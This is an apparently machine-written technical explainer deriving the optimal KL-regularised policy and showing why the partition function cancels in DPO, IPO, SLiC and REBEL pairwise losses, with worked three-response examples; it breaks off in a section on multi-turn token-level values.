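# The partition function in preference optimisation: why it cancels in DPO, IPO and other pairwise losses, and what losses on single responses do instead

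## The training objective and its sum-to-one constraint

Preference optimisation methods adjust a language model after its initial training so that its responses score higher on some measure of what people want. The best-known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*; identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a close relative. Both start from an older reinforcement learning problem, that of finding probabilities over responses that earn a high reward without straying far from the model as it was before the adjustment. This problem has an exact solution on paper, but the solution contains a number for each prompt that is hard to compute. This number, called the partition function or normaliser, makes the probabilities sum to one. It cancels in a loss that compares two responses to the same prompt, but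 remains in a loss that scores responses one at a time, which therefore needs a value for it.

### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A prompt $x$ is the text that a user sends to the model, and a response $y$ is the model's whole reply, including the marker that ends it. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the product of the probabilities of the tokens in a response is $\pi(y|x)$, the probability of that response given the prompt. Researchers in reinforcement learning call $\pi$ a *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Training starts from a fixed model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good a response is. It may come from a second network trained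 on human comparisons, a program that checks the answer, or a user's thumbs-up, counted as 1.

The remaining ingredient is a measure of how far the trained policy has moved. For one response the natural measure is the log-ratio, $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ (all logarithms here are natural ones). It is positive if the response has become more likely than it was under the reference, and negative if it has become less likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the log-ratio over responses drawn from the trained policy:

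$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Individual log-ratios can have either sign, but this average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. This result, known as Gibbs' inequality, is needed later.

For each prompt, the objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

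Training also averages the objective over prompts. This does not change the derivation, because a policy with no restriction on its form can set its probabilities for each prompt separately. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because a learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and because a policy with no penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

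As a small example, suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 2, and let $\beta = 1$. If the policy stays at the reference, the expected reward is 0.9 and the divergence is zero, so the objective is 0.9. If the policy puts all its probability on C, the expected reward rises to 2, but the divergence rises to $\log(1/0.2) = 1.609$, so the objective falls to 0.391. The optimum lies somewhere between these two policies.

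### Solving for the best policy

The unknowns are the probabilities $\pi(y|x)$, one for each response, and they have to sum to one. The standard tool for such a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier: an extra unknown $\lambda(x)$ that multiplies the amount by which the constraint fails. *Not All Prompts Are Equal* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for multimodal models, sets out the steps in full. Write $J(\pi)$ for the objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. The Lagrangian is then

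$$\mathcal{L} = J(\pi) + \lambda(x)\Big(1-\sum_y\pi(y|x)\Big).$$

Pick one response $y$ and differentiate with respect to its probability. The derivative of $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + 1$, so setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + 1\Big) - \lambda(x) = 0.$$

Solving for the log-ratio and taking exponentials turns this into

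$$\pi(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(-1-\frac{\lambda(x)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The last factor does not depend on $y$. It is the same for every response to the prompt, and the constraint alone determines it. Summing both sides over all responses must give one, so the factor has to be $1/Z(x)$, where

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

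This is the normaliser, and the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

The calculation did not impose the constraint that probabilities be non-negative, but the solution satisfies it because an exponential is always positive. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, since any other value would make the KL divergence infinite. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) shows that this stationary point is the only maximum, because the expected reward is linear in the probabilities and the negative KL divergence is strictly concave.

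Setting $\exp(-1-\lambda(x)/\beta)$ equal to $1/Z(x)$ and taking logarithms gives the multiplier itself:

$$\lambda(x) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta.$$

So the normaliser is the multiplier of the sum-to-one constraint, written in another form. The multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable objective changes as the required sum increases from one. If the probabilities had to sum to $s$ instead, the best choice would be $s\,\pi^*$ and the objective would be $s\,\beta\log Z(x) - \beta s\log s$. The slope of this at $s=1$ is $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta$.

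The extra $-\beta$ comes from how one extends the KL formula to numbers that do not sum to one. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses an unnormalised version of the divergence, which adds the total reference probability and subtracts the total policy probability. For probability distributions, these two terms cancel and leave the divergence unchanged. In the Lagrangian, however, they add $\beta$ to the derivative, so the multiplier becomes exactly $\beta\log Z(x)$.

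None of this is specific to language models. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) used the same Lagrangian for decision processes long before preference optimisation, with one multiplier for each state. The sign and scale of $\lambda$ vary between papers, depending on how each writes its objective. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses a different multiplier, which enforces a fixed limit on the KL divergence. It plays the role of $\beta$ and has nothing to do with the probabilities summing to one.

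### The soft value and the equation behind the losses

The quantity $\beta\log Z(x)$ turns up so often that it has its own symbol and name. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, write it as $V^*(x)$ and define it as

$$V^*(x) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big],$$

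where $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ means the average over responses drawn from the reference policy. This is the soft value of the prompt: the normaliser, converted into units of reward. A second proof of the solution explains the word "value". The objective for any policy $\pi$, good or bad, equals

$$V^*(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

an identity that Zhang states as a lemma. It follows from substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into the objective and collecting terms. By Gibbs' inequality the subtracted term is smallest, namely zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. The formula for the optimum therefore comes out again without any calculus, and $V^*(x)$ turns out to be the highest score that any policy can reach on that prompt.

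In the toy case the three terms of $Z$ are $0.5\,e^{1}=1.359$, $0.3\,e^{0}=0.3$ and $0.2\,e^{2}=1.478$. They add up to $Z=3.137$, so $V^*=1.143$ and $\lambda=0.143$.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Reward | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$ | $\pi^*$ | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.857 |

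The expected reward under $\pi^*$ is 1.375 and the divergence is 0.232. The difference is 1.143, which equals $V^*$, consistent with the identity. A's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.433, even though its reward of 1 is above the reference policy's average of 0.9. This is because a response's probability rises only when its reward exceeds the soft value, which is 1.143 here.

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the equation from which the losses in this field start:

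$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + V^*(x).$$

The equation holds for every response separately, with the same $V^*(x)$ each time. (The main text of Richemond and colleagues gives this value with the correct sign, but the appendix on cancellation reverses it.) Most training methods replace $\pi^*$ with the model being trained and adjust it to bring the equation closer to holding on the responses in the data. The *residual* measures how far the equation is from holding for one response. It is the reward, minus an estimate $V(x)$ of the soft value, minus $\beta$ times the current log-ratio. At the exact optimum, with $V=V^*$, the residual is zero for every response.

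### Why the normaliser is out of reach

$Z$ is easy to compute for three responses, but for a language model it sums over every possible token sequence. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ sequences of length 100, and computing $Z$ would require a reward for each one.

The sum simplifies in special cases. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) considers a reference model that is a Markov chain, where each token depends only on the one before it, with a reward that adds up over pairs of neighbouring tokens. The exponential of the total reward is then a product of one factor per step. Multiplying each transition probability by its exponentiated reward gives a matrix, and multiplying a vector of ones by that matrix once per step gives the whole sum. This method does not work for real language models, which condition on all the text so far, or for real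 reward models, which score the entire response, because the factors no longer separate.

The definition of $V^*$ does leave another way in, since $Z$ is an average under the reference policy. One can sample responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, score each of them and average $\exp(r/\beta)$. Rafailov and colleagues call even this estimate expensive, and the exponential is one reason why it can be a poor one. In the toy case C makes up a fifth of the reference policy's responses but nearly half of $Z$. The imbalance gets rapidly worse as $\beta$ shrinks:

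| $\beta$ | $V^*$ | $\pi^*(A)$ | $\pi^*(B)$ | $\pi^*(C)$ | C's share of $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.925 | 0.504 | 0.274 | 0.223 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.143 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.471 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 1.839 | 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 99.99% |

The last two columns agree because a response's share of $Z$ is its probability under $\pi^*$. When $\beta$ is large, the policy stays close to the reference and $V^*$ is close to the average reward, 0.9. As $\beta$ shrinks, the policy concentrates on the best response and $V^*$ approaches the maximum reward, 2. A sample of ten responses from the reference misses C about 11% of the time, and any estimate of $V^*$ from a sample without C is at most 1, which is a large error at $\beta=0.1$. Rafailov and colleagues used values this small in their sentiment experiment, where they ran DPO with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Sampling also requires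 access to the reference policy and a way to score new responses, and a log of old responses with user ratings provides neither.

### What it means to satisfy the constraint

At every step, a language model passes its scores through a softmax, a function that returns positive numbers that sum to one. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the probabilities of all complete responses also sum to one, at least if responses have a bounded length, as Zhang assumes. This holds before, during and after training with any loss, even one that uses a bad value of $Z$.

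What can break the constraint is the set of targets. Suppose that a loss uses some estimate $V(x)$ and pushes every residual towards zero. A residual of zero means that the response has probability

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-V(x)}{\beta}\Big),$$

and over all responses these target probabilities sum to $\exp\big((V^*(x)-V(x))/\beta\big)$. The sum is one if $V(x)=V^*(x)$ and at no other value. Leave the constant out of the toy case, so that $V=0$, and the targets for A, B and C are 1.359, 0.300 and 1.478. Two of them are impossible even taken alone. Set $V=2$ instead and the targets are 0.184, 0.041 and 0.200, which add up to 0.425; each looks like a reasonable probability, but no policy over three responses can have all of them at once. A softmax model in either position settles on a compromise, and the compromise is generally not $\pi^*$.

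Richemond and colleagues use the same argument to prove that $(\pi^*, V^*)$ is the only global optimum of the squared-residual loss. The theorem requires that the training data can contain every response the reference policy can produce, and no others. In the toy case, if the data only ever contain A and B, the model can match both of their targets exactly with $V=2$ and give the remaining 0.775 of its probability to C. The loss is then zero even though the policy and the value are both wrong.

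Even when the target probabilities sum to one, a particular network may be unable to represent them. Zhang calls a target policy *realizable* if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces it. Realizability depends on the network's capacity, so a better estimate of $V^*$ does not help.

The soft value also doesn't indicate which response is better. Adding 5 to every reward in the toy case multiplies $Z$ by $e^{5}$ and raises $V^*$ by 5, but leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues call rewards that differ only by such a per-prompt shift equivalent, and show that each class of equivalent rewards has one member for which $Z(x)=1$. That member is the reward minus its soft value, which is −0.143 for A, −1.143 for B and 0.857 for C. These are the log-ratios in the first table (times $\beta$, which is 1 here). A normalised policy can have these log-ratios, but it cannot have the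 same log-ratios all shifted by a constant. Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt removes the shift. A single reward of 1 for A still includes it, so that reward alone doesn't show that the policy should make A less likely than the reference model does.

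## How to derive a pairwise loss in which the normaliser cancels

At the optimum, the reward of a response equals $\beta$ times its log-ratio plus the soft value $V^*(x)$. Take two responses to the same prompt, $y$ and $y'$, and write the equation for each:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+V^*(x),\qquad r(x,y')=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y'|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}+V^*(x).$$

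Both equations contain the same $V^*(x)$, so subtracting one from the other removes it. What remains on the right is $\beta$ times a difference of log-ratios, which needs only the probabilities that two language models assign to two known texts. For any policy $\pi$, call this quantity the *margin*:

$$\Delta_\pi(y,y')=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}\right).$$

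At the optimum, the margin equals $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$. We get a training method by replacing $\pi^*$ with the model being trained and choosing an outer function $\ell$ that penalises margins inconsistent with the data. DPO, IPO and REBEL have this form, and so does SLiC if log-ratios replace the plain log-probabilities in its published loss. These methods differ in the outer function and in the information the data contain about the two responses.

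In the three-response example, A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, so the rewards differ by 1. With $\beta=1$, the log-ratios of A and B under the optimal policy are −0.143 and −1.143, which also differ by 1. For C and B, both differences are 2. None of these differences depends on the soft value of 1.143.

The subtraction removes nothing that the policy needs, because the model's softmax supplies the constant that cancels. If a policy's margins match the reward differences for every pair of responses, then the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio is the same number, $c(x)$, for every response. So $\pi(y|x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp((r(x,y)-c(x))/\beta)$, and since the probabilities sum to one, $c(x)$ has to be $V^*(x)$. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses essentially this argument to show that an exact fit recovers the optimal policy.

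### DPO and the Bradley–Terry model

People who compare two responses report a choice and not a pair of rewards, so DPO needs an assumption that links the two. The Bradley–Terry model (1952) gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is $\exp(r(x,y))$, this becomes

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

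where $y_1\succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. A rater who follows this model prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(1)=0.731$ and C to B with probability $\sigma(2)=0.881$.

Now put the expression for the reward at the optimum into the fraction. Each exponential becomes $e^{V^*(x)}$ times a factor that depends on the response. The factor $e^{V^*(x)}$ multiplies the numerator and both terms of the denominator, so it divides out, and the preference probability is $\sigma(\Delta_{\pi^*}(y_1,y_2))$. Rafailov and colleagues then fit the policy by maximum likelihood. With $y_w$ for the response that the rater chose and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

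$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta_\pi(y_w,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Suppose A's true reward is 1 higher than B's and, over many comparisons, raters prefer A $\sigma(1)=73.1\%$ of the time. The average loss is $-0.731\log\sigma(\Delta)-0.269\log\sigma(-\Delta)$. Its derivative with respect to the margin $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)-0.731$, which is zero at $\Delta=1$, so the loss is minimised when the margin equals the true reward difference. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every margin is initially zero and the loss is $\log 2=0.693$ whatever the rewards are.

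The gradient for one comparison is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\Delta_\pi(y_w,y_l)\big)\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\Big].$$

The weight in front of the bracket is large when the model has the two responses in the wrong order, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the language model degenerate. The normaliser appears in neither the weight nor the bracket. (The gradient widens the gap between the two responses, which can happen while both become less likely.)

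The comparisons contain no information about $V^*(x)$. Adding 5 to the rewards of both A and B leaves the probability of preferring A at 0.731, so no number of comparisons could reveal the shift. DPO therefore loses no information by leaving $V^*(x)$ out.

The normaliser cancels even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, though the reward is then only an approximation to what people want. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO has the same optimum as fitting a Bradley–Terry reward and then solving the KL-penalised problem with it, even when no such reward reproduces the preferences exactly. This requires only that a best-fitting reward exists and has finite values.

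### IPO: the same cancellation without a reward

The values are not always finite. If every rater prefers A to B, fitting the Bradley–Terry model requires $\sigma(r(x,A)-r(x,B))=1$, and so an infinite reward difference. The optimal policy then gives B zero probability however large $\beta$ is. Azar and colleagues point out that small datasets can produce this by chance, since a response that 80% of people prefer may well win all of the few comparisons it appears in.

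Their alternative starts from the preference probabilities. Let $\mu$ be the sampling distribution, the source of the responses in the data, and let $\Psi$ be any non-decreasing function. For each response define

$$g(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'\,|\,x)\big)\big],$$

and maximise the expected value of $g$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds function $\log(q/(1-q))$ and the Bradley–Terry model holds, $g$ is the reward minus its average under $\mu$. That is a per-prompt shift of the reward, so the optimal policy is the one DPO finds. For IPO, $\Psi$ is the identity, and $g(x,y)$ becomes the win rate of $y$ against a response drawn from $\mu$. It always lies between 0 and 1, and no reward model enters its definition.

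This objective has the same form as before, with $g$ in place of $r$, so its optimum is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(g(x,y)/\beta)}{Z_g(x)},$$

with a normaliser $Z_g(x)$ computed from win rates. The constant leaves when one divides the probability of $y$ by the probability of $y'$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(y'|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{g(x,y)-g(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

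Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $\Delta_{\pi^*}(y,y')=g(x,y)-g(x,y')$.

In the toy case, if $\mu$ is the reference policy and raters follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.523, 0.308 and 0.730, and $Z_g=1.667$. The optimal probabilities are 0.506, 0.245 and 0.249 for IPO, and 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471 for DPO. Under IPO, the log-ratios of A and B are 0.012 and −0.203, so they differ by 0.215, as do the win rates of A and B. IPO and DPO cancel different normalisers and have different optimal policies. At the same $\beta$, IPO stays closer to the reference here because two win rates can't differ by more than 1.

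A squared loss on $\Delta_\pi(y,y')-(g(x,y)-g(x,y'))$ would do the job, but it requires the win rates, and a dataset records only who won each comparison. Azar and colleagues replace the difference in win rates with an indicator $I$, which is 1 if $y$ won and 0 if $y'$ won. This looks wrong at first, because the average of $I$ for a given pair is the probability that $y$ beats $y'$, which is not the difference in their win rates. It works because the margin is itself a difference, $a(y)-a(y')$, where $a(y)$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of $y$. When one expands the square, the margin meets its target only in a product, and averaging over the opponent turns $I$ into a win rate. If $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $\mu$, both versions of the product average to

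$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[a(y)\,(2g(x,y)-1)\big],$$

so the two losses differ by a constant that does not depend on the policy.

Each recorded comparison then counts twice, once in each order. The winner-first order contributes $(\Delta-1)^2$ and the loser-first order contributes $\Delta^2$. Half their sum is $(\Delta-\tfrac12)^2$ plus a constant, which gives the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta_\pi(y_w,y_l)-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big].$$

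Azar and colleagues write it without the factor $\beta$ in the margin, so that their target for the difference of log-ratios is $1/(2\beta)$.

An example from Azar and colleagues shows how a target of one half for every comparison, close or lopsided, can still recover differences in win rate. The data contain one comparison per pair of three responses: $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, and $a$ beats $c$. The three margins cannot all be one half, because the margin of $a$ over $c$ is the sum of the other two. The least-squares fit gives margins of 1/3 for $a$ over $b$, 1/3 for $b$ over $c$, and 2/3 for $a$ over $c$. If $\mu$ is uniform and a response counts as winning half the time against itself, the win rates of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, and their differences are exactly these margins. With a uniform reference and $\beta=1$, the policy gives the three responses probabilities of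 0.448, 0.321 and 0.230.

Azar and colleagues trained a policy with each loss on this dataset for 18,000 steps. DPO put all the probability on $a$ for every value of $\beta$, whereas IPO stayed near the reference when $\beta$ was large. This confirms the algebra, but a simulation with three actions is weak evidence of how the two losses compare on a language model.

### SLiC and REBEL

In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a summarisation model with a ranking loss, using human feedback that others had collected for a different model. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a ranking term, which raises the likelihood of the preferred response above that of the other by a margin $\delta$, and a supervised fine-tuning term, which keeps the model near its starting point. The ranking term is a hinge, $\max(0,\,\delta-\log\pi(y_w|x)+\log\pi(y_l|x))$.

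This version has no normaliser to cancel, because it uses plain log-probabilities, and the fine-tuning term, not a KL penalty, ties it to the starting model. Replacing the log-probabilities with $\beta$ times the log-ratios brings it into the same family as DPO and turns the ranking term into $\max(0,\delta-\Delta_\pi(y_w,y_l))$. $V^*(x)$ then cancels for the usual reason, but the minimum is in the wrong place. A pair in which A beats B 73% of the time and a pair in which C beats B 88% of the time, each taken alone, both have their lowest average loss at $\Delta=\delta$. The hinge therefore preserves which response wins more often but not by how much. Cancellation does not guarantee that a loss leads to $\pi^*$, because that depends on the outer function.

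REBEL uses scores in place of choices. Gao and colleagues first write down the squared residual for one response and observe that it contains $Z(x)$, which is hard to approximate. Given two scored responses to the same prompt, they fit the difference instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REBEL}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta_\pi(y,y')-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)^2\Big].$$

Training runs in rounds, and the reference in each round is the policy at the start of that round. In each pair, one response comes from this policy and the other from either the same policy or a fixed dataset. Each round has its own normaliser, which cancels. If the policy solves every round exactly, then after $T$ rounds it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(Tr/\beta)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, so moving the reference reduces the penalty for leaving the original model to $\beta/T$. Two rounds in the toy case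 give A, B and C probabilities of 0.248, 0.020 and 0.732.

Gao and colleagues report that REBEL outperformed DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this work, on a summarisation task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The comparison with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because REBEL draws new responses in every round while DPO trains on a fixed set.

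| Method | What the data record | Outer function | Margin at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The preferred response | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | Log-odds of the preference |
| IPO | The preferred response | $(\Delta-\tfrac12)^2$ | Difference in win rates |
| SLiC, with log-ratios | The preferred response | $\max(0,\delta-\Delta)$ | $\delta$, for close and clear preferences alike |
| REBEL | Both scores | $(\Delta-(r-r'))^2$ | Difference in rewards |

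(The last column assumes that one policy can satisfy all the pairs at once, which for SLiC it usually can't.)

### Ranked lists

Sometimes a rater orders several responses from best to worst. The Plackett–Luce model treats such a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of the remaining $K-1$, and so on, each time choosing a response with probability proportional to $\exp(r(x,y))$. With the responses numbered in ranked order,

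$$p(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_K\,|\,x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

With $K=2$ this is the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the expression for the reward as before. In each of the $K$ fractions, $e^{V^*(x)}$ multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator, so it cancels. The remaining sums run over the listed responses, not over everything the model could write.

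For the ranking C, A, B the reward version is $\frac{e^2}{e^2+e+1}\times\frac{e}{e+1}=0.665\times0.731=0.486$. Replacing the rewards 2, 1 and 0 with the log-ratios 0.857, −0.143 and −1.143 gives the same 0.486. (One can also subtract an average over several responses from each of them, which serves the same purpose when the data are scores.)

### Other divergences

The logarithm in the KL divergence turns the constraint into a single factor, $Z$, with an explicit formula. In many cases where no such formula exists, the normaliser still cancels. An *f-divergence* is the average of $f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the reference, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the KL penalty used so far, which many papers call "reverse KL" to distinguish it from the version with the two policies swapped.

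Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, solve the reward problem for a general $f$. They use one multiplier $\lambda(x)$ for the sum-to-one constraint and one multiplier $\alpha(x,y)\ge 0$ per response for the constraint that its probability is not negative. With $u(y)=\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ and $f'$ for the derivative of $f$, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

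$$r(x,y)=\beta f'(u(y))+\lambda(x)-\alpha(x,y).$$

For KL, $f'(u)=\log u+1$, and $\lambda(x)$ comes out as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta$. For other divergences one has to find the $\lambda(x)$ at which the probabilities sum to one, and there is generally no closed formula for it. Take the forward KL divergence, $f(u)=-\log u$, in the toy case. The optimal probabilities are $\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda-r)$, so $\lambda$ must satisfy

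$$\frac{0.5}{\lambda-1}+\frac{0.3}{\lambda}+\frac{0.2}{\lambda-2}=1.$$

This is a cubic equation, and with $n$ different rewards it would have degree $n$. The root that makes all the probabilities positive is 2.389, which gives probabilities of 0.360, 0.126 and 0.514. A pairwise loss doesn't require solving this equation, because it uses only the difference in $f'(u)$ between two responses. Here $f'(u)=-1/u$ is −1.389 for A and −2.389 for B, so the difference is again 1.

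Before reaching this result, the main text of Wang and colleagues' paper writes the optimum for every divergence with a normaliser $Z(x)$ as a divisor. That formula is correct only for KL, because only an exponential turns an added constant into a common factor. The proof in the paper's appendix keeps $\lambda(x)$ as an added term, which is correct for the other divergences too.

The multipliers $\alpha(x,y)$ can differ between responses, so subtracting one response's reward from another's may not remove them as it removes $\lambda(x)$. They are zero for every response that has a positive probability at the optimum. Wang and colleagues prove that they are all zero if the reference gives every response a positive probability, $f'$ is invertible, and $f'$ is undefined at zero. Both KL divergences meet the conditions on $f'$, as do the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) and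 the α-divergences between the two KLs. The margin is then $\beta f'(u(y))-\beta f'(u(y'))$, and the DPO loss applies to it unchanged.

The chi-squared divergence, $f(u)=(u-1)^2$, fails the last condition because its derivative, $2(u-1)$, exists at zero. With $\beta=1$ the toy case still works, because the optimal probabilities of 0.525, 0.165 and 0.310 are all positive. With $\beta=0.4$ the optimal probability of B is exactly zero. The reward difference between A and B calculated from $f'$ is then 0.857 instead of the true value of 1, and the missing 0.143 is the multiplier on B's non-negativity constraint. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not always necessary, and a user of the chi-squared penalty cannot tell in advance for which prompts the derivation will fail. Total variation distance fails more thoroughly because its derivative takes only two values, so a reward difference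 doesn't determine a ratio of probabilities.

The choice of divergence affected both alignment accuracy and the variety of responses when Wang and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a public set of dialogue preferences. Reverse KL gave the highest accuracy, 67.2%, and the least varied responses. Forward KL gave the most varied responses but an accuracy of only 54.3%. Jensen–Shannon was close to reverse KL on both measures.

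### When the constants do not match

For the KL penalty, the derivation holds if both responses share the same prompt, reference policy and $\beta$, and the loss depends on the rewards only through their difference. $V^*(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reference policy and $\beta$, so if any of these differs between the two responses, the $V^*$ terms do not cancel.

In the toy case, the soft value is 1.143 at $\beta=1$ and 1.839 at $\beta=0.1$. If the two responses in a pair used these different values of $\beta$, the soft values would not cancel and would leave a remainder of 0.696. This derivation therefore does not justify dividing each log-ratio by the length of its response, which is equivalent to using a separate $\beta$ for each response. $\beta$ can change between training steps as long as both responses in each pair use the same value. The two responses must also share a reference.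 If the reference for one of them gave A, B and C equal probabilities, its soft value at $\beta=1$ would be 1.309, leaving a remainder of 0.166.

The last condition fails if the rewards themselves are used as Bradley–Terry strengths, so that the probability of preferring C to A is $2/(2+1)$. Adding a constant to both rewards changes this fraction, so the normaliser stays in the loss. It also stays if one adds to DPO a term that fits the reward of the preferred response alone.

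The source of the responses is not among the conditions. People, older models or the current policy may have written them, and $V^*(x)$ still cancels. (IPO's replacement of win rates by recorded outcomes does need independent draws from one distribution, but that concerns its target.)

A comparison across prompts does the most damage. If $y_1$ answers $x_1$ and $y_2$ answers $x_2$, then

$$r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)=\Delta_{\pi^*}+V^*(x_1)-V^*(x_2),$$

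where the margin now compares log-ratios from different prompts. Let the second prompt be the toy prompt, and let the first be an easier one, with the same reference probabilities and every reward 5 higher. The worst response to the easy prompt has reward 5, and the best response to the hard one has reward 2. A Bradley–Terry rater prefers the former with probability $\sigma(3)=0.953$, and DPO would train the margin towards +3. Under the optimal policy the margin is $-1.143-0.857=-2$. The loss would reward the model for producing the worst answer to the easy prompt, merely because the prompt was easy.

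Rafailov and colleagues describe shifting the rewards to average zero on every prompt as common practice with reward models. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. Subtracting the reference average of 0.9 from the toy rewards leaves a soft value of 0.243, which varies between prompts with the spread of the rewards.

Cross-prompt pairs can also arise by mistake. The DPO code that Rafailov and colleagues published takes a batch of log-probabilities and two lists of positions, one for the preferred responses and one for the others. The code doesn't check that paired positions share a prompt, so an indexing error would cause training on cross-prompt pairs without an error message.

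### Conversations with several turns

A single response is already a sequence of decisions, one per token, and each partial text has a soft value of its own. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show why these values do no harm. Let $s_t$ be the text after $t$ tokens, $a_t$ the next token, and $V^*(s_t)$ the highest penalised reward that any policy can expect from $s_t$ onwards. At the optimum,

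$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

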